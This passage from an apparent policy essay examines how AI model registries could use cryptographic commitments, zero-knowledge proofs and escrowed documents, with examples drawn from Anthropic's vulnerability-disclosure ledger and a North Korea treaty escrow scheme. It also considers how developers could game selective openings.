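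The 95% confidence applies to a single test. If the developer submitted 20 versions of Alder that all fell just short of the standard, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. The registry should therefore publish the number of attempts along with the successful proof.

### Claims without an agreed definition

A developer can prove a claim only if someone has written it as an exact check. When such a check exists, a proof can be stronger than a test, which covers only the cases someone tried. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) prove that a hidden program obeys a public rule in every possible run. In one example, the program exchanges messages to open a connection between two computers, and the rule is that it must eventually stop waiting for a reply. Their faster method handled systems with about two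 million possible states in two hours.

No comparable rule exists for "Alder is safe". An official could replace the phrase with something measurable, such as refusing 99% of a fresh set of dangerous requests, and a developer could in principle prove that. People would still disagree about which requests to include and what counts as a refusal. If another AI model graded the answers, the developer would have to prove that model's computation too. The flower audit had the same limitation, because measuring how similar two pictures are doesn't settle whether one infringes the other's copyright. The registry should publish the exact definition beside each proof, so that readers don't assume the proof covers more than it does.

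The table shows how far proofs had come by December 2026. It counts Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, as close enough to frontier scale.

| Claim about a registered model | Where proofs stand | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The filing gives a training-compute figure above 10²⁶ operations | Possible at frontier scale | Whether the filed figure is true |
| A particular book is not on the committed data list | Possible at frontier scale, with 100 million entries tested | Whether training used other data |
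| The committed model gives this one-token answer to this question | Possible at frontier scale, at 72 to 94 times the normal cost | Whether customers get the same build |
| The committed model passes a fresh multiple-choice test | Should be possible at frontier scale, by repeating the one-token proof | Whether the questions suit the intended use |
| Every token of a reply follows the model's rules | Smaller models only, up to 32 billion parameters and without hiding the weights | Whether the reply is true |
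| The committed data and method produced these weights | Small models only, such as image classifiers | Whether someone poisoned the data |
| The system obeys an exact rule in every possible run | Small programs only, and not language models | Whether the rule covers what matters |
| The training data infringes nobody's copyright | No agreed definition that a program can check | A developer can prove a similarity score instead |
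| The model is fair | No single agreed definition | A developer can prove one chosen measure instead |
| The model is safe | No agreed definition | A developer can prove results on particular tests instead |

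## Opening the commitment later

After an accident, a court may want to read Alder's whole evaluation report. A zero-knowledge proof that the model once passed a test won't be enough, so the developer will have to open the commitment. The court's expert can check in seconds whether the opened report matches the commitment, but someone has to decide years earlier which events force an opening, who may read the report, and what happens if the developer can't or won't produce it.

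### Who sees what, and when

An incident is the most urgent reason to open a commitment. If Alder helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, investigators need the evaluation report that day. Litigation is slower and usually requires less disclosure. A copyright owner who sues over Alder's training data needs the data list but not the security measures, and the judge can restrict the list to lawyers and experts who must keep it confidential.

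A fixed opening date suits facts that lose value at a fairly predictable rate. Alder's exact training compute would interest competitors at launch but probably not three years later. A fixed date also helps readers who have no power to demand a document, such as journalists and historians.

Some secrets lose their value after a particular event. A prompt that defeats Alder's safeguards becomes harmless once the developer fixes the weakness, as does a description of locks once the developer changes them. The developer is usually the first to know about such an event and has little reason to announce it, so the schedule should also include a latest date for opening the commitment. The periods in this schedule for Alder are invented.

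| Sealed item | Opens in confidence | Opens to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The regulator already has it | Three years after launch |
| Evaluation report | To investigators, within a day of a serious incident | Once the developer has fixed the weaknesses, or after five years |
| Security measures | To investigators, after a theft | Once the developer has replaced them, or after ten years |
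| Data list | To a court, in a copyright case | No date |
| Weights | To inspectors or a court's expert, on the developer's premises | No date |

Opening a commitment in confidence creates a new risk if the document leaks. People can usually doubt whether a leaked document is genuine, but anyone who has the document, its salt and its proof can show others that it is the registered version. A court can reduce this risk by giving the lawyers the document without the salt, which they would need to authenticate it, and giving the salt only to its own expert, who does the check and reports the result.

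### How well a company kept its promise

Anthropic's cryptographic commitments to reports of software flaws let outsiders see how well a company keeps a voluntary promise to open its commitments. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) published 15 SHA-3 hashes of documents about unrepaired flaws. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They wanted to hold themselves accountable, but acknowledged that the hashes proved nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty".

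Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic met that deadline, because it runs from the day the company reported each flaw, and the list of hashes doesn't include those dates. If Anthropic had reported every flaw by 7 April, when the post appeared, the last deadline would have been 20 August. In mid-July Anthropic still hadn't opened any of the 15 commitments, though it may not have been late. It is unclear how many it has opened since. A calendar date beside each hash would have let readers see whether the company was late.

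The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's much larger disclosure ledger, which it launched in May. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), on 2 November the ledger listed 217 of its 7,349 entries as fixed, up from 202 on 26 August. That share, about 3%, is the nearest available figure for opened commitments, but it isn't exact because Anthropic reveals a finding when its disclosure window closes, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

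Anthropic provides what a reader needs to check whether the opened documents match their hashes, but no outsider appears to have published such a check. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that some of the company's totals disagreed. For example, the page's list of CVEs, the standard public identifiers for software flaws, had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. A short program could check every opened document, so a registry should run one at each opening and publish the result.

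Anthropic has missed some of its deadlines. In June, Garrity calculated that 168 more sealed findings would pass the 90-day mark within a month, but the company didn't update the ledger until late August. Garrity also noticed that the reveal dates in the ledger didn't match the days the findings appeared there. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, acknowledged that some serious findings were past the company's deadline and still not public. The company gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

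In the same announcement, Anthropic shortened the window to 30 days for the two most serious grades of flaw and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic says other AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so it can no longer expect a flaw to stay private for months. Garrity had counted 18 opened findings that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, which also suggests that these flaws don't stay secret for long.

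### What a legal duty adds

A company can shorten its own schedule more quickly than legislators could change a 90-day window fixed by law, but it can also lengthen the schedule without a good reason. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances, and it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

A company that breaks its promise mainly damages its reputation. Public hashes increase that damage a little, because people like Garrity can count the entries that are still sealed. A legal duty adds a deadline that the developer can't move, a penalty for missing it, and an official who can enforce both.

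The duty should allow for extensions, since publishing a report on a weakness before it is repaired can hurt people. Anthropic gives critical infrastructure as an example of software that its owners can't always repair in 30 or 45 days. The regulator should decide whether to grant each extension and record the new date and the reason in the log. The law should also allow a date to be brought forward when circumstances change, as Anthropic does with its seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already using. The law should create the duty before developers file, to avoid claims for compensation.

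### A sealed map of weapons sites

Arms control is harder, because no court can order a state to open a commitment. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list on the first day and open it site by site as the talks advanced. The researchers call this an escrow, although North Korea would keep the list rather than give it to a third party.

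The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree with a leaf for every place where a site could be. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country, from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east. Its points are one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree, or roughly a mile) apart, which gives (7 × 60) × (6 × 60) = 151,200 points. Only 100 to 200 of them were likely to have a site to declare. The remaining leaves contain commitments to nothing, which outsiders can't distinguish from a commitment to a missile base.

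A point's coordinates determine its place in the tree. Its column and row numbers, written side by side in binary, form an 18-digit string, and each digit determines whether the path from the root goes left or right at the next level. North Korea therefore couldn't hide a site by putting it in an unexpected leaf.

This makes it possible to prove that a site was not declared. Suppose American analysts see suspicious activity at a place that North Korea hasn't yet revealed. They send the coordinates, and North Korea opens that leaf with a proof of 18 hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash is 256 bits. If the leaf describes a site, both sides plan an inspection for later. If it is empty, North Korea has proved that it declared nothing there, and inspectors visit to check whether there was anything to declare. Neither answer reveals anything about the other 151,199 points. Philippe and colleagues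 argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything from the beginning.

A leaf can also be opened in stages, because one message contains the hash of another:

leaf = H(r₁ ‖ r₂ ‖ d ‖ H(m))

Here d is the outer information, such as the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. The inner message m contains the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal d early in the talks and m just before inspectors arrived. The inner message needs its own salt because the number of warheads is easy to guess.

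North Korea chooses one of the two random numbers, r₁, which works as the salt. The inspectors choose the other, r₂, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after they chose it, so North Korea can't pass off an old declaration as a new one. A public log shows the latest time someone could have made a commitment, while r₂ shows the earliest.

If the parties want regular updates, North Korea makes a new declaration in each period and signs its root together with a hash of the previous signed commitment:

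Sₜ = Sign(rootₜ ‖ H(Sₜ₋₁))

Anyone who holds the latest signed commitment can then detect a change to any earlier one. The two sides don't need to trust the same hash function. Each can propose one, and Philippe and colleagues describe ways to combine the two so that the result is secure if either function is.

### A training calendar for Alder's developer

To adapt the map to a developer's filing, suppose Alder's developer has 20 computer halls and the registry wants to know which models it trained in them. The calendar has one leaf per hall for each of the year's 52 weeks, or 1,040 leaves. Five binary digits can number the halls and six can number the weeks, so the tree has 11 levels.

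1. In January, the regulator sends the developer a fresh random number. The developer fills in all 1,040 leaves for the past year and signs the root together with a hash of the previous year's signed commitment. It then submits the result to the log.
2. The outer message in each leaf records only whether any training took place in that hall that week. The inner message names the model and gives the amount of computation.
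3. In June, an employee tells the regulator about a secret training run in hall 7 in week 31. The regulator asks for leaf 00111 011111.
4. If the outer message records training, the developer opens the inner one, and the regulator looks up the model in the registry. If it records none, inspectors compare that answer with the hall's electricity use for the week.

Without the filing calendar, a developer caught with an unregistered model could say it forgot to file it. But if an opened leaf contains a denial of the training run, it shows that the developer signed a specific false statement months before anyone asked about the run.

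The map has a leaf for every possible site because North Korea's borders are known, but the calendar could be missing a hall. If the developer rented a twenty-first hall from a cloud company and left it out, there would be no leaf to open. To catch this, the regulator would need its own list of halls, perhaps from the companies that rent them out.

### Opening the weights themselves

A developer could even agree in advance to publish its weights one day. It would put a hash of the weights in the model's ID each time it deployed a version, so that it couldn't quietly sell two different models as Alder 2. It would run its published safety tests in a secure enclave, which would record every question and answer along with the hash. It would also place a copy of the weights in escrow, to be released once a condition fixed at the start was met.

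One possible condition for releasing Alder's weights is that freely downloadable models have overtaken it on every risk its developer tracks. Criminals would then gain little from the release. After the release, anyone could hash the weights, rerun the old safety tests and compare the answers with the recorded ones, as long as the software always gave the same answer to the same question.

Publishing the weights once a model is no longer unusually dangerous would let the public check more than any other opening, but developers would have strong objections. The model could still earn money, and its weights could reveal design choices that the developer uses in newer models. The developer might also postpone the release by adding new risks to the list, so the list of risks and the tests for them should be fixed on the day of the commitment. Someone other than the developer would have to decide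 when the model had met the condition for release. Until then, the hash in the model's ID should be salted, so that buyers of stolen weights can't use it to confirm that the weights are genuine.

### When the developer can't open

If the developer loses a document's 32-byte salt, it can't prove that the document is the registered one, even if the document is intact. The regulator should therefore keep a copy of every salt.

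A deleted file is worse, since nobody can rebuild it from a hash. The regulator can keep the documents, but the developer may have the only copy of the weights. Random checks can reveal a loss while there is still time to investigate. Suppose the regulator asks Alder's developer to open 20 random chunks of the weights every three months. If the developer has deleted everything, it fails the first check. If it has lost 1% of the chunks, each check has about an 18% chance of detecting the loss, and 16 checks over four years have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once.

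A registry can withdraw a document after publishing it. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, but if it unpublishes a finding, it withholds the report and the data needed to check the hash. Readers who saved a copy can still check it. A registry should have a library or archive save every public opening on the day it happens.

If the developer goes bankrupt, its staff leave and its creditors sell what they can. The weights may be its most valuable asset, and a buyer may not know about the duty to open the commitment. The law should transfer that duty to whoever buys the weights, and the registry should add a log entry naming the new holder. If no buyer appears, the escrow agent or the regulator needs a right to the files and enough money to store them. The developer could pay for this storage when it registers the model.

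### When the developer won't open

A developer that still has the file and the salt may refuse to produce them. If Alder's evaluation report would make the developer lose a $50 million lawsuit, it would rather pay a $1 million fine than hand the report over. The law could let the court presume that the report supports the accusation until the developer opens the commitment. It could also add a daily fine and let the regulator search the premises. The arms-control scheme has a similar threat, because an empty leaf leads to an inspection.

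A less obvious tactic is to open only the favourable parts. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might want to choose the order of openings and start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. They note that the United States would be more confident if inspectors could pick sites at random.

A developer that chooses which leaves to open can hide failures. Say Alder's evaluation report has a separate leaf for each of 200 tests, and the model failed 40 of them. The developer could open 20 passes and show no failures. If someone else picked 20 tests at random, the chance of finding no failures would be under 1%. The registry should therefore choose the leaves using public random numbers generated after the commitment. It should also require the developer to open some items together, such as a test result and the number of attempts.

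The developer could also make many contradictory commitments and open only one. It might commit to one assessment that predicts an accident and another that predicts none, then open whichever turns out to be right. With ten yes-or-no predictions, 1,024 commitments would cover every combination, so the developer could always open one that got all ten right.

A registry can prevent this by accepting only one assessment per model in each period, linking it to the previous one, and requiring the developer to account for every commitment it has made. Publishing the total isn't enough, as Anthropic's ledger shows. On 2 November, EconoTimes counted 419 entries marked as withdrawn and 1,654 marked as duplicates. If Anthropic marks an entry either way before revealing the finding, the public sees little more than the hash and the date, so an outsider can't tell a real duplicate from an embarrassing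 finding.

Anthropic would gain little by committing to contradictory reports of software flaws, so the innocent explanation is much more likely. A developer would have a stronger motive to commit to contradictory safety assessments. The regulator should open a random sample of withdrawn assessments in private and publish how many the developer had a good reason to withdraw.
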